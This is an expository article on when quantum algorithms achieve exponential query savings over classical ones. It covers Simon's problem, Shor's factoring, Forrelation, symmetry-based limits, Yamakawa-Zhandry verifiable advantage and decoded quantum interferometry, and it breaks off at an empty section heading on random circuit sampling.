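Blanc and colleagues ask literally whether BQP is larger than BPP relative to a random oracle, and nobody knows the answer. Proving that PromiseBPP and PromiseBQP are equal relative to a random oracle would show that they are equal without one, and hence that a classical computer can factor numbers in polynomial time. Proving that BQP is larger on most inputs would require PromiseBPP ≠ PromiseBQP. The remaining possibility is a problem that separates BQP from BPP only on a vanishing share of inputs, and the current theorems don't rule out an independent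 proof that such a problem exists.

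## Structured inputs on which exponential savings remain

The simulation theorem lets the classical algorithm fail on a small fraction of all strings. For long strings, even a tiny fraction contains an enormous number of inputs, and all the proven exponential savings in reads on yes-or-no questions depend on such rare inputs. These inputs have a pattern that runs through the whole string. A quantum algorithm can use interference to detect the pattern, which doesn't show up in a small sample of bits.

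### Simon's problem

Like the version without a promise, Simon's original problem takes a list of 2ⁿ numbers, but here the list is guaranteed to have a nonzero shift s. This means that two different positions hold the same number exactly when they differ in every bit where s has a 1 and in no others. The task is to find s. The yes-or-no version asks whether the first bit of s is 1.

This list for n = 3 has the shift 101:

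| Position | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 6 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 0 |

One run of the quantum algorithm goes as follows:

1. Put all eight positions into superposition with equal amplitudes, and make one query to attach to each position the number it holds.
2. Measure the number. If the result is 0, only positions 010 and 111 remain, each with amplitude 1/√2.
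3. Apply a Hadamard transform, which spreads each position over all eight 3-bit strings. A position contributes to a string with a plus sign if the two have an even number of 1s in common, and with a minus sign otherwise.
4. Measure the string.

Step 3 makes the two positions, 010 and 111, interfere. Without it, the measurement would give one of them at random, which reveals nothing about s. Position 010 has no 1s in common with the string 001, and position 111 has one, so their contributions to 001 cancel. For the string 101, the counts are zero and two, so the contributions add up. The measurement can give 000, 010, 101 or 111, each with probability 1/4. These are the strings that have an even number of 1s in common with s.

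The same four results are possible whichever number appears in step 2, because all pairs differ by the same shift. Results from different runs can therefore be combined. The result 010 shows that the second bit of s is 0, and 111 shows that s has an even number of 1s. Together they leave 101 as the only possible value of s. In general the algorithm needs n − 1 independent results, and getting them takes fewer than n + 1 runs on average.

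Aaronson (2022) notes in *How Much Structure Is Needed for Huge Quantum Speedups?* that the number of quantum queries grows like n and the number of classical reads grows like 2^(n/2), as in the version without a promise.

Very few lists satisfy the promise. For n = 3, a list has 24 bits, so there are 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists. Each of the 7 nonzero shifts sorts the positions into 4 pairs, which can be given different numbers in 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 ways. So 7 × 1,680 = 11,760 lists satisfy the promise, or 0.07 percent. For n = 4, about 4 lists in 10 billion do, and for n = 5, about 3 in 10²⁵. A classical algorithm could fail on all the lists that satisfy the promise without its failure rate exceeding any δ of practical interest.

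### Period finding and factoring

Simon's problem has no known practical use. According to Aaronson, nobody has found a concrete version, with a program in place of the boxes, that a classical computer can't solve easily. But Peter Shor took from it the key idea for solving a problem that does arise in practice, finding the period of a list that repeats at regular intervals.

To factor a number M, Shor's algorithm picks a base a and finds the period of the remainders when 1, a, a², a³ and so on are divided by M. For M = 15 and a = 7, the remainders are 1, 7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, 13 and so on. The period is 4, so 7⁴ − 1 is a multiple of 15. It factors as (7² − 1)(7² + 1), or 48 × 50. The greatest common divisor of 48 and 15 is 3, and that of 50 and 15 is 5. A classical computer finds common divisors quickly, so the hard part is finding the period. If the period is odd or gives only trivial divisors,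 the algorithm tries another base.

The quantum part starts like Simon's algorithm. Suppose it queries positions 0 to 15 and then measures the remainder 4, which leaves positions 2, 6, 10 and 14 in the superposition. It then applies a quantum Fourier transform instead of a Hadamard transform, so each contribution has a direction, like a clock hand, rather than just a plus or minus sign. Position i's contribution to outcome z is turned by i·z/16 of a full circle. For z = 1, the four contributions are a quarter turn apart and cancel. For z = 4, they all point the same way. Only outcomes 0, 4, 8 and 12 survive, the multiples of 16/4. Outcome 12 gives the fraction 12/16 = 3/4, whose denominator is the period. In practice, the period rarely divides the number of positions, so the likely outcomes are only close to such multiples. Rounding the resulting fraction to a nearby one with a small denominator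 still recovers the period.

*Forrelation* (Aaronson and Ambainis, 2014) cites a proof that finding the period in a list of N numbers takes a constant number of quantum queries but at least about N^(1/4) classical reads. If the period is k, two random positions hold the same number with probability about 1/k, so a classical algorithm needs about √k reads to find a match, which is about N^(1/4) when k is near √N.

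This proof applies to lists whose numbers give no other clue to the period. In factoring, the numbers are remainders of powers, and a classical algorithm knows both M and a. It may be able to use them without going through the list at all. As *Classical algorithms for Forrelation* (2021) points out, the speedup in factoring rests on the belief that this additional structure doesn't make the problem much easier for classical computers. Ben-David (2019), in *The Structure of Promises in Quantum Speedups*, gives the conjectured running time of the best known classical method on an n-bit number as

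e^(O(n^(1/3)·log^(2/3) n)).

This grows faster than any power of n but much more slowly than 2ⁿ.

### Forrelation

Simon's and Shor's algorithms look for repeated values. Forrelation, a problem that Aaronson introduced in 2009, has a regularity that is harder to see. The input consists of two lists f and g, each with N = 2ⁿ entries that are +1 or −1. The question is whether g resembles the Fourier transform of f, which is the list

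f̂(y) = (1/√N)·Σ ±f(x).

The sum runs over all positions x, and the sign is minus if x and y have an odd number of 1s in common. The forrelation Φ is the average of g(y)·f̂(y) over all y, and it lies between −1 and 1.

For N = 4, the list f = (+1, +1, +1, −1) is its own Fourier transform. If g is the same list, Φ is 1. If g consists only of +1s, Φ is 1/2. If g = (+1, −1, +1, +1), Φ is 0. The promise is that Φ is either at least 3/5 or between −1/100 and 1/100, and the algorithm must determine which.

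A quantum computer can do this with one query. It puts an extra qubit into a superposition of 0 and 1, which creates two branches. In one branch, the query turns the entries of f into the signs of the amplitudes, and a Hadamard transform then produces amplitudes proportional to f̂. In the other branch, the same query loads the entries of g. Recombining the branches, much as in Deutsch's two-box algorithm, makes matching amplitudes add and opposite ones cancel. The acceptance probability is exactly

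(1 + Φ)/2.

The algorithm accepts with probability at least 0.8 if Φ is at least 3/5, and at most 0.505 if Φ is close to 0. If it also rejects a quarter of the time without querying the input, it errs with probability at most 0.4 in either case, and repeating it a few times makes it reliable.

Aaronson and Ambainis proved that a randomised classical algorithm needs at least on the order of √N/log N reads. In their model of a forrelated pair, the correlation between any entry of f and any entry of g is at most 1/√N, so a small sample of both lists looks like independent coin tosses. For N = 2⁴⁰, √N is about a million.

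No one-query quantum algorithm can achieve a much larger saving. Aaronson and Ambainis showed that a classical algorithm can estimate the acceptance probability of any one-query quantum algorithm, on every input, using on the order of √N reads. For any fixed number T of quantum queries, N^(1 − 1/(2T)) reads are enough.

### The same algorithm on random strings

If all entries of f and g are fair coin tosses, the average of Φ is 0 and the average of Φ² is 1/N. The acceptance probability therefore has mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4N). For N = 2⁴⁰, it typically differs from 1/2 by about 0.0000005.

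The read-and-fix algorithm stops once the variance is at most ε²δ/2. With ε = δ = 0.1 this threshold is 0.0005, so for N = 512 or more the algorithm outputs 1/2 without reading any bits. Reading any single bit would have helped little, because each has an influence of only 1/N².

The output is wrong on forrelated pairs, but these are extremely rare. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent coin tosses, at most a fraction e^(−0.18N) of all pairs have Φ of at least 3/5, or about 1 in 10⁸⁰ for N = 1,024.

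The simulation theorem and the classical lower bound thus apply to the same quantum algorithm without contradiction. The algorithm's acceptance probability is a degree-2 polynomial that is close to one half on nearly all strings and far from one half on a few. The simulation theorem allows a classical algorithm to err on those few strings, as in the variants of Simon's problem, but the lower bound does not.

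In this version of Forrelation, only the yes inputs are rare. Nearly all long random pairs have Φ close to 0, so they satisfy the promise as no inputs. In *Forrelation is Extremally Hard* (2025), Uma Girish and Rocco Servedio studied a version in which both kinds of input are rare. There Φ is exactly 1 or −1, so the acceptance probability is 1 or 0 and a single quantum query gives the answer with certainty. Randomised classical algorithms still need at least on the order of N^(1/4) reads, and possibly √N.

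Like Simon's problem, Forrelation has no known practical version. A practical version would need two short programs that compute forrelated lists without making the connection obvious to anyone who studies the code. Aaronson called this "the hard part" in a 2025 reply on his blog.

### Rare promises that don't help

A problem can allow only a polynomial saving even when very few inputs satisfy its promise. In the collision problem, for example, a list of N numbers either has no repeats or contains each of its numbers exactly twice, and the algorithm has to tell which. Lists that satisfy Simon's promise are a special case of the second kind. They make up 1 in 15 lists of that kind when N is 8 and 1 in 135,135 when N is 16.

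Aaronson notes that a quantum computer almost finds a collision with a single query. As in Simon's algorithm, querying all positions in superposition and measuring the number leaves a superposition of two positions that hold the same number. Measuring that state twice could reveal both positions, but the first measurement destroys it, and another run usually produces a different pair. Simon's algorithm can still combine results from different runs because every pair has the same shift, whereas the pairs in the collision problem have nothing in common that would make this possible.

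The best quantum algorithm reads about N^(1/3) numbers, then uses Grover's algorithm to search the rest of the list for a match. This takes on the order of N^(1/3) queries in total, and Aaronson and Yaoyun Shi proved that no quantum algorithm does better. A classical algorithm needs about √N queries. For a trillion numbers, the quantum algorithm needs roughly ten thousand queries and the classical one roughly a million.

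Another rare promise is that the list contains each number from 0 to N − 1 exactly once. Ben-David proved that under this promise, no yes-or-no question allows a superpolynomial quantum saving. If a quantum algorithm can answer the question with T queries, a classical algorithm that never errs can answer it with on the order of T¹² reads. Smaller savings are possible. For example, Grover's algorithm can check whether the number 0 is in the first half of the list with roughly the square root of the number of reads needed classically. Ben-David's result also holds when the possible inputs are all the rearrangements of some other fixed list.

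| Promise and question | Share of lists of 8 numbers | Share of lists of 16 numbers | Quantum queries | Classical reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden shift: is its first bit 1? | 0.07% | 4 in 10 billion | about log N | about √N |
| All numbers different or all in pairs: which? | 1.3% | 6 in 100,000 | about N^(1/3) | about √N |
| Each number exactly once: is 0 in the first half? | 0.24% | 1 in 880,000 | about √N | about N |

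Simon's promise is the rarest of the three, but its greater rarity doesn't produce the exponential saving, and a promise can even be too rare to allow one. *A Framework for Ruling Out Quantum Speedups* (Huffstutler, Kapshikar and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem of Aaronson and Ben-David that an error-free classical algorithm needs at most on the order of Q²·(log S)² reads, where Q is the quantum query complexity and S is the number of legal strings. If only a million strings are legal, (log₂ S)² is about 400, however long the strings are.

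### Symmetry

The answer to the collision problem doesn't change if one rearranges the list or renames the numbers. John Watrous conjectured in 2002 that no problem with this symmetry has a superpolynomial quantum saving. Aaronson and Ambainis proved this in the paper that also contains their conjecture about random strings. They showed that the quantum query complexity of such a problem is at least the seventh root of its classical query complexity, up to logarithmic factors.

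*A note on the quantum query complexity of permutation symmetric functions* (Chailloux, 2018) improved this to a cube root and dropped the condition about renaming the numbers. The proof gives a classical algorithm that reads the numbers at about T³ random positions and fills a new list of the original length with copies of them, in random places. It then simulates the T-query quantum algorithm on the new list, which requires no further reads. By a theorem of Mark Zhandry, a quantum algorithm making T queries can barely distinguish such a list from a random rearrangement of the original, so the simulation gives the right answer about as often as the quantum algorithm does.

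The new list often breaks the promise, since a list without repeated numbers becomes one with many. The proof still works because a quantum algorithm also has an acceptance probability on inputs that break the promise. The proof fails for Simon's problem because a random rearrangement would destroy the hidden shift.

In November 2026, Huang, Li and colleagues reduced the number of classical reads needed to match T quantum reads to the order of T², in *Optimal Separations Between Randomized and Quantum Query Complexity under Permutation Symmetry*. No smaller power is possible, because searching for a 1 is permutation-symmetric and Grover's algorithm does it in about the square root of the number of reads a classical algorithm needs.

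Much less symmetry can still rule out a large saving. A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines. Suppose the input is a table that shows whether each pair of points is joined, and the answer doesn't depend on the points' names. With 10 points, the table has 45 entries, and renaming the points gives about 3.6 million of the roughly 10⁵⁶ possible rearrangements of the table. Ben-David, Childs and colleagues (2020) proved in *Symmetries, graph properties, and quantum speedups* that on the order of T⁶ classical reads are still enough for every such problem. Huang and colleagues lowered this to T⁴. They also hid a generalised version of Forrelation in a graph to show that the exponent 4 is nearly optimal.

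The result depends on how the input represents the graph. Exponential savings are possible if a query returns the neighbours of a vertex instead of an entry in the adjacency matrix. Ben-David and colleagues based their example on a graph of two binary trees, each of depth n, whose leaves are joined by a random cycle. A quantum algorithm that starts at one root reaches the other with a number of queries polynomial in n. A classical algorithm needs about 2^(n/2) queries, because once it reaches the middle it has no efficient way to find the edges that lead to the other root.

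Ben-David and colleagues also found that base size gives a dividing line for a large class of symmetries. The base size of a symmetry is the size of the smallest set of positions for which knowing where any allowed rearrangement moves them determines where it moves the rest. If every rearrangement of N positions is allowed, the base size is N − 1. For tables that describe graphs, it grows like √N. One version of Simon's problem asks whether a list has a shift or no repeated numbers. Its symmetries are the rearrangements that respect bitwise addition of positions, and their base size is only log₂ N + 1.

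For primitive symmetries, the building blocks of all others, superpolynomial quantum speedups are impossible if the base size grows like a power of N. If the base size grows more slowly than any power of N, at least one problem with that symmetry has a superpolynomial speedup. The criterion doesn't identify which one, and many other problems with the same symmetry may have no large speedup.

### Extending a problem to all strings

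Huffstutler and colleagues found a criterion that applies to every promise, with or without symmetry. Like their later proof of the conjecture, it uses completions, which assign answers to the strings that violate the promise. The quantum saving over error-free classical algorithms is at most polynomial if and only if some completion is at most polynomially harder for a quantum computer than the original problem.

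For one direction of the proof, an error-free classical algorithm also outputs something on every illegal string, and these outputs define a completion that is just as easy to compute. For the other, a completion is a total problem, so the 1998 theorem of Beals and colleagues converts a quantum algorithm for it into a classical one.

The criterion is exact, but it largely restates the question, since finding a good completion can be as hard as finding a good classical algorithm. It also compares quantum algorithms only with classical ones that never err, so the Deutsch-Jozsa problem counts as having an exponential saving, although the saving over randomised algorithms is not exponential. Huffstutler and colleagues list a similar criterion for randomised algorithms as an open problem.

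A promise allows no superpolynomial saving if an algorithm can check with few queries whether a string satisfies it. The completion of the problem covers all strings, and its answer is defined as no on every string that violates the promise. A quantum algorithm can solve the completion by first checking the promise and then running the original algorithm.

A promise must be hard to check to allow a superpolynomial saving, but not every hard-to-check promise allows one. Simon's promise is hard to check because changing one number in the list breaks it, and even a quantum computer needs on the order of 2^(n/2) queries to find a single changed entry among 2ⁿ. The promise that every number occurs exactly once is also hard to check, because a list could contain a single repeated number, but by Ben-David's theorem this promise allows no large saving.

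### No general description

Nobody has a practical test that identifies all the promises that allow exponential savings. Aaronson considers a full characterisation "too much to hope for", much like a complete description of the problems that classical computers can solve quickly. Instead, he orders many of the problems researchers have studied by how much structure they have. Searching for a single 1 has no structure, and the collision problem has a little. Both allow only polynomial savings.

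Some problems get their structure from a group, a set with an operation similar to addition. In Simon's problem and period finding, the group is commutative, meaning a + b equals b + a. For problems of this type, there are typically quantum algorithms that need exponentially fewer reads of the input than classical ones and also run fast.

In other groups, such as the rearrangements of a list, the order in which two elements are combined does matter. Mark Ettinger, Peter Høyer and Emanuel Knill showed in 1997 that a few quantum queries are also enough for the corresponding problems in these groups. One of these problems is graph isomorphism, which asks whether two graphs are the same except for the names of their points. But computing the answer from the query results may take exponentially many steps, and no one has found a fast quantum algorithm for graph isomorphism despite decades of work.

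## Search and sampling problems on random inputs

The simulation theorem covers yes-or-no questions. When a problem has many correct outputs, a quantum computer can use exponentially fewer reads than a classical one, even on completely random strings. Scott Aaronson described such problems in *BQP and the Polynomial Hierarchy* (2009), but their answers are very hard to check. In *Verifiable Quantum Advantage without Structure* (2022), Yamakawa and Zhandry found a problem whose answers a classical computer can check quickly.

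### Fourier sampling and Fourier fishing

Aaronson's problems use the same Fourier transform as Forrelation, but with a single list f of N = 2ⁿ random entries, each +1 or −1. The transform gives every n-bit string z a coefficient f̂(z). The squared coefficients add up to N, so they average 1.

A quantum computer puts all positions into superposition and makes one query, which turns the entries of f into the signs of the amplitudes. It then applies a Hadamard transform and measures. The measurement gives the string z with probability f̂(z)²/N. Producing strings with these probabilities is called Fourier sampling. For example, if a list of eight entries has −1 in the last place and +1 everywhere else, the coefficient of 000 is 6/√8, or about 2.1, and the other seven coefficients have size 0.7. The measurement then gives 000 with probability 56 percent and each other string with probability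 6 percent.

For a long random list, the coefficients follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The quantum algorithm favours the large ones:

| Size of the coefficient | Share of all strings | Share of quantum outputs |
|---|---|---|
| at least 1 | 32% | 80% |
| at least 2 | 4.6% | 26% |

Fourier fishing turns this into a search problem. The input is n random lists, and the algorithm must output one string for each. At least 75 percent of the strings must have a coefficient of size 1 or more, and at least 25 percent must have a coefficient of size 2 or more. The quantum algorithm makes one query to each list and fails with probability exponentially small in n.

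A classical algorithm needs exponentially many reads. Each list entry either adds 1/√N to a coefficient or subtracts it, so k reads reveal a contribution of at most k/√N. For n = 50, reading 300,000 entries reveals a contribution of less than 0.01 to any coefficient. Because the unread entries remain random, the coefficient of whichever string the algorithm picks still has about a 5 percent chance of being 2 or more in size. Over many lists, the algorithm will almost certainly not reach 25 percent.

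The answers are hard to check for a similar reason. Aaronson notes that computing a coefficient means adding up 2ⁿ bits. A coefficient of 2 means that the entries of f match a pattern of signs in N/2 + √N places instead of N/2. A classical computer has to read a substantial share of the list to detect such a small excess by sampling. An algorithm that succeeds only occasionally therefore can't be rerun until a valid answer turns up, because each answer is so hard to check. Laboratory sampling experiments, which the next section covers, have the same difficulty.

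Aaronson also proved that Fourier fishing stays hard for a classical computer that can solve any problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a tower of classes built on NP, in a single step. His proof hides a majority question in one randomly chosen coefficient. Nothing in the input reveals which coefficient it is, so a classical program that imitated the quantum algorithm couldn't avoid the corresponding string. It would output that string more often when the coefficient is larger, so estimating this frequency would answer the majority question. That would contradict known limits on logic circuits with few layers. Ran Raz and Avishay Tal proved the corresponding result for decision problems only in 2018, using a variant of Forrelation.

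### A code and a random condition

Yamakawa and Zhandry made the answers easy to check by combining a random oracle with an error-correcting code. A code is a set of strings, called codewords, that differ in many places. In a Reed-Solomon code, each codeword lists the values of a polynomial. For example, with arithmetic modulo 5, the polynomial 2 + 3x has the values 0, 3, 1 and 4 at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, so 0314 is a codeword. Two different polynomials of degree 1 agree in at most one place. Yamakawa and Zhandry use a folded version, which merges neighbouring values into larger symbols, here (0, 3) and (1, 4).

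The oracle assigns a random bit to every possible symbol at every position of a codeword. The task is to find a codeword whose symbol at each position was assigned a 1.

The two conditions are easy to meet separately but hard to meet together. Half of all symbols are acceptable at any position, so finding one takes two reads on average. Any polynomial of low enough degree gives a codeword.

For example, the construction allows codewords of 511 symbols, where each symbol consists of 513 18-bit numbers. The polynomials have degree at most 220,200, which gives 2^3,963,618 codewords. A codeword is acceptable at all 511 positions with probability 2⁻⁵¹¹, so there are about 2^3,963,107 valid answers.

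### The quantum algorithm

A quantum computer can easily prepare a superposition of all codewords, and another of all strings with acceptable symbols. To get only the strings in both sets, it would have to multiply the two amplitudes of each string, which no quantum operation does directly. After a Fourier transform, however, multiplying amplitudes corresponds to adding strings, which a quantum computer can do. The algorithm has six steps:

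1. For each position, put all symbols into superposition, query their bits and measure the result. If it is 1, only acceptable symbols remain. If it is 0, start again for that position.
2. In a second register, prepare a superposition of all codewords. This takes no queries.
3. Apply a quantum Fourier transform to both registers. The second register now holds a superposition of the codewords of a related code, the dual code. The first holds a superposition of error strings, in which each symbol is zero with probability about one half and otherwise almost uniformly random.
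4. Add the dual codeword to the error string. The first register now contains a dual codeword with about half of its symbols wrong.
5. Run a classical decoding method in superposition to work out the dual codeword from this noisy version, and subtract it from the second register. That register is now zero.
6. Apply the inverse Fourier transform to the first register and measure it. The result is a nearly uniformly random valid codeword.

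Step 5 makes the interference possible. Different pairs of dual codewords and error strings can add up to the same noisy string, and the amplitudes of those pairs have to combine. They can't combine while the second register still records which dual codeword each contribution came from.

The decoding works because the dual code has a lot of redundancy. In the example, its polynomials have degree at most 41,941, and a known method can list all the codewords that fit as long as fewer than about 60 percent of the values are wrong. Decoding fails when there are too many errors. This is exponentially rare, but combining the amplitudes involves an exponentially large scaling factor, which could magnify the failures. Much of Yamakawa and Zhandry's proof shows that, for nearly all random oracles, this doesn't happen.

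Step 1 takes two attempts per position on average, or about 1,000 queries for 511 symbols. *Unconditional Certified Randomness without Structure* (2026) notes that all the queries can be made in a single parallel round. The parallel-query theorem of Blanc and colleagues shows that quantum speedups for decision problems need either structured inputs or several rounds of queries. This search problem has an exponential saving in queries with unstructured inputs and only one round.

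### Why classical algorithms need so many reads

The obvious classical method is to choose acceptable symbols at as many positions as a polynomial can fit, find that polynomial, and check whether its symbols at the remaining positions are also acceptable. In the example, the polynomial has enough free coefficients to fit 430 positions. The symbols at the other 81 are acceptable only by luck, so the method takes about 2⁸¹, or 2.4 × 10²⁴, attempts.

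Yamakawa and Zhandry proved that no classical method avoids this kind of growth. For every fixed c below 1, a classical algorithm that makes 2^(nᶜ) reads has only an exponentially small probability of finding a valid codeword of n symbols, however much other computation it does.

The proof uses a property of the code called list recovery. An algorithm's reads give a list of known symbols for each position. Even if the lists are long, relatively few codewords match them at almost every position. When the algorithm has read the bits for all but a small fixed share ζ of the symbols in a codeword it might output, the remaining bits are still fair coin tosses, so the codeword is valid with probability about 2^(−ζn). The number of these candidate codewords grows more slowly than 2^(ζn), so adding up their chances still gives an exponentially small probability of success.

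Checking an answer takes one read per symbol, 511 in the example, and a short calculation to confirm that the string is a codeword. Anyone can do this without secret information, so the problem is an NP search problem. Yamakawa and Zhandry proved that, relative to a random oracle, quantum computers can solve it in polynomial time and classical computers cannot. The earlier results show that a comparable separation for decision problems on most inputs would require proving that quantum computers are more powerful than classical ones without an oracle.

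This quantum algorithm may fail for a few unusual oracles, but Yamakawa and Zhandry also constructed a version that works for every oracle. The quantum computer chooses a short rule that flips some of the oracle's bits in a random-looking way, solves the problem on the modified oracle, and includes the rule in its answer. To keep a classical algorithm from exploiting the choice of rule, the problem requires solutions on many separate parts of the oracle, all with the same rule. This search problem has an exponential quantum speedup without any promise on the input. Beals and colleagues proved in 1998 that no decision problem can have such a speedup without a promise.

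### Hash functions

A hash function is a public program that scrambles data into a short string of bits. Cryptographers often prove a scheme secure by treating a hash function such as SHA-2 as a random oracle. Yamakawa and Zhandry used their problem to show that such a proof can hold against classical attackers but fail against quantum ones.

The function that takes a codeword and outputs the oracle's bits for its symbols is easy to compute, but a subexponential number of classical reads isn't enough to invert it. A quantum computer can find an input for any chosen output by keeping the symbols with the required bits in step 1. Yamakawa and Zhandry also constructed a function for which finding two inputs with the same output is hard for classical computers and easy for quantum ones, and a digital signature scheme that only quantum computers can break. Their earlier examples relied on the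 unproved assumption that a problem called learning with errors is hard. The separation doesn't necessarily extend to pseudorandom generators, where an attacker only has to answer the yes-or-no question of whether a string came from the generator or is truly random.

These results do not break SHA-2. The quantum speedup for inverting a random oracle or finding collisions in it is at most polynomial. It becomes exponential only when the inputs are restricted to codewords.

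If SHA-2 replaces the random oracle, a quantum computer can run the algorithm on an actual program. The classical lower bound then becomes a conjecture, because an attacker can study the program instead of querying it. Yamakawa and Zhandry consider the conjecture plausible, since the known schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function are contrived. If the conjecture is true, the quantum advantage wouldn't depend on the algebraic structure behind public-key encryption, as the advantage in factoring does. Aaronson points out that running the algorithm would still require a large error-corrected machine, because the decoding is at least as complicated as Shor's algorithm.

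### Why the simulation theorem doesn't apply

Estimating probabilities to within ε doesn't help find a valid answer when each valid answer is extremely unlikely. In the example with 511 symbols, each valid codeword appears with probability about 2^−3,963,107. In Fourier sampling, a typical string has probability about 2^−n.

Estimating the output's bits separately doesn't help either. Any 429 symbols of a random valid codeword look almost exactly like independent random choices of acceptable symbols, which a classical algorithm can produce with about two reads each. The algorithm fails to find a valid codeword because the remaining symbols must also be acceptable.

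One can often reduce a search to yes-or-no questions by asking whether some valid answer begins with 0, fixing the first bit accordingly, and repeating this for each later bit. Yamakawa and Zhandry's algorithm doesn't answer these questions. Some valid codeword almost certainly begins with the fixed prefix while that prefix is short. Once the prefix is long, a random valid codeword will almost never begin with it, so running the algorithm doesn't show whether such a codeword exists.

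### Why there must be many valid answers

The simulation theorem does apply to search problems in which most inputs have only one valid answer. Each bit of the answer is the solution to a decision problem, and a quantum algorithm that finds the whole answer with probability at least two thirds, using T queries, also solves each of these decision problems. Yamakawa and Zhandry made essentially this argument in 2022 for any quantum algorithm that always gives the same output on the same input. At the time, the argument depended on the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture.

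If the answer has M bits, the classical algorithm can allow each bit to be wrong on at most a fraction δ/M of the inputs, so that all bits are right on at least a fraction 1 − δ. With the sharper limit derived earlier, this multiplies the number of reads for a single bit by M^4.5, which is a billion for M = 100 but still polynomial in M.

The same reasoning extends to problems with a small number of valid answers, at most K. The classical algorithm sorts all possible outputs at random into 100K² groups, which almost certainly puts the valid answers in different groups. It then estimates how often the quantum output falls into each group, and how often it does so with a particular bit equal to 1. For a group that contains one likely answer and little else, comparing these estimates reveals the answer bit by bit. The algorithm then picks one of the likely groups at random, in proportion to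 the estimates. The number of reads is polynomial in T, K and M. An exponential saving on random inputs therefore requires the number of valid answers to grow faster than any fixed power of T and M.

Having many valid answers isn't enough to give a search problem a large quantum speedup. If answers to Yamakawa and Zhandry's problem didn't have to be codewords, there would be even more of them, and a classical algorithm could find one with an average of two reads per position.

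The argument also shows that a quantum computer can't solve the original problem by always giving the same answer. Yamakawa and Zhandry used this to design a test that certifies random bits. If a device that makes few queries keeps producing valid codewords, its outputs must contain randomness, even if its manufacturer is dishonest. Their proof assumed the simulation theorem, which Turturean has since established. Two papers from August 2026 had sought the same result without that assumption. *Certified Randomness without Structure Against Shallow-Query Adversaries* covers devices that make their queries in few rounds, while *Unconditional Certified Randomness without Structure* is aimed at a result without such restrictions.

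According to *Separating QMA from QCIP with a Classical Oracle* (2026), researchers have also used the problem to show that, when a quantum computer checks a proof with access to a suitable oracle, a proof in the form of a quantum state can be more powerful than one written in ordinary bits.

### Decoded quantum interferometry

*Optimization by Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (Jordan, Shutty and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar combination of a Fourier transform and a decoder to optimisation. Its main example is optimal polynomial intersection. For a prime p, the input lists the allowed values for each x from 1 to p − 1. The task is to find a low-degree polynomial whose values, modulo p, are allowed for as many x as possible.

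The input is short enough to write out in full, unlike Yamakawa and Zhandry's oracle. Classical and quantum computers can both read the whole input, so any large quantum advantage must be in running time.

The algorithm starts with a superposition of error patterns that contain at most ℓ errors, and stores the constraints in the signs or directions of their amplitudes. It then computes a short summary of each pattern, from which a decoder can identify and erase the pattern itself. A Fourier transform of the summaries gives a superposition of polynomials, in which those that satisfy more constraints tend to have larger amplitudes. This preference becomes stronger the more errors the decoder can correct. If half of all values are allowed for each x, the expected share of satisfied constraints is

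1/2 + √(r(1 − r)),

where r is ℓ divided by the number of constraints. With one tenth as many coefficients as constraints, the decoder can handle r = 1/20, and the quantum algorithm satisfies about 71.8 percent of the constraints. The best known fast classical method, Prange's algorithm, satisfies about 55 percent. It works like the obvious classical attack on Yamakawa and Zhandry's problem, choosing a polynomial that meets a tenth of the constraints and leaving the rest to chance.

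Jordan and colleagues proved how well the quantum algorithm performs, but nobody has proved that a fast classical algorithm can't match it. Such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) still lists the question as open.

A second example from Jordan and colleagues shows the risk of relying on known classical methods. They built a system of 50,000 equations in 31,216 binary variables. Their quantum algorithm would satisfy at least 83.1 percent of the equations. Simulated annealing, a standard classical method, needed 73 hours on five processor cores to match this. But they then wrote a classical program tailored to such systems that satisfied 88 percent in seven minutes on one core.

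The proven and conjectured parts differ from problem to problem:

| Problem | Form of the input | Quantum performance | Classical hardness | Checking an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier fishing | random oracle | proved | proved for reads | exponentially slow |
| Yamakawa-Zhandry | random oracle | proved | proved for reads | fast |
| Yamakawa-Zhandry with SHA-2 | public program | expected | conjectured | fast |
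| Polynomial intersection | written out in full | proved | conjectured | fast |
| The system of 50,000 equations | written out in full | estimated from decoder tests | a classical program does better | fast |

Later work has improved the quantum algorithms for polynomial intersection. *A nearly linear-time Decoded Quantum Interferometry algorithm for the Optimal Polynomial Intersection* (Rosmanis, 2026) reduced the running time to nearly linear in the problem size. The algorithm in *Worst-Case Quantum Algorithm for Optimal Polynomial Intersection Beyond Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (Horinaga and Yamakawa, 2026) works for every choice of allowed sets, not just random ones. When about half of all values are allowed, it satisfies every constraint if the number of coefficients is more than three quarters of the number of constraints. The original method can satisfy every constraint only when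 the two numbers are equal.

Jordan and colleagues also argue that an extended version of their algorithm would probably solve Yamakawa and Zhandry's problem. If it would, no classical method that treats the constraints as an oracle could efficiently imitate the algorithm in general, though a classical method might still exploit the details of a particular problem. *A provable quantum advantage for approximate optimization via decoded quantum interferometry* (2026) returns to the oracle setting, where unconditional lower bounds are possible, but its oracle follows a different distribution from the independent random bits that Yamakawa and Zhandry use.

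## Quantum supremacy experiments and the building of quantum computers

Soon after the proof became public, Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told his 137,000 followers on X that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Ashley Montanaro, who had proved a special case of the conjecture in 2012, pointed out such misreadings. Aaronson replied on his blog on 8 November 2026 that the theorem rules out one type of quantum supremacy, for yes-or-no questions about random oracles, and that he and Ambainis had already conjectured that this type didn't exist.

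Aaronson wrote that the theorem doesn't undermine any speedup that researchers expected. Shor's algorithm queries a periodic list, which is far from random. Simulations of quantum physics and chemistry generally don't involve an oracle. Yamakawa and Zhandry showed that exponential speedups are possible for search problems even with a random oracle.

His reply says little about laboratory experiments, although "quantum supremacy" usually refers to them. John Preskill introduced the term in 2012, and many researchers now say "quantum advantage" instead. *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (Hangleiter, 2026) sets three conditions for a demonstration. A programmable quantum device must solve a task specified in advance. The classical computing time must grow disproportionately faster than the quantum time as the task gets larger. And the device must have done something that no existing classical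 computer can do.

### Random circuit sampling

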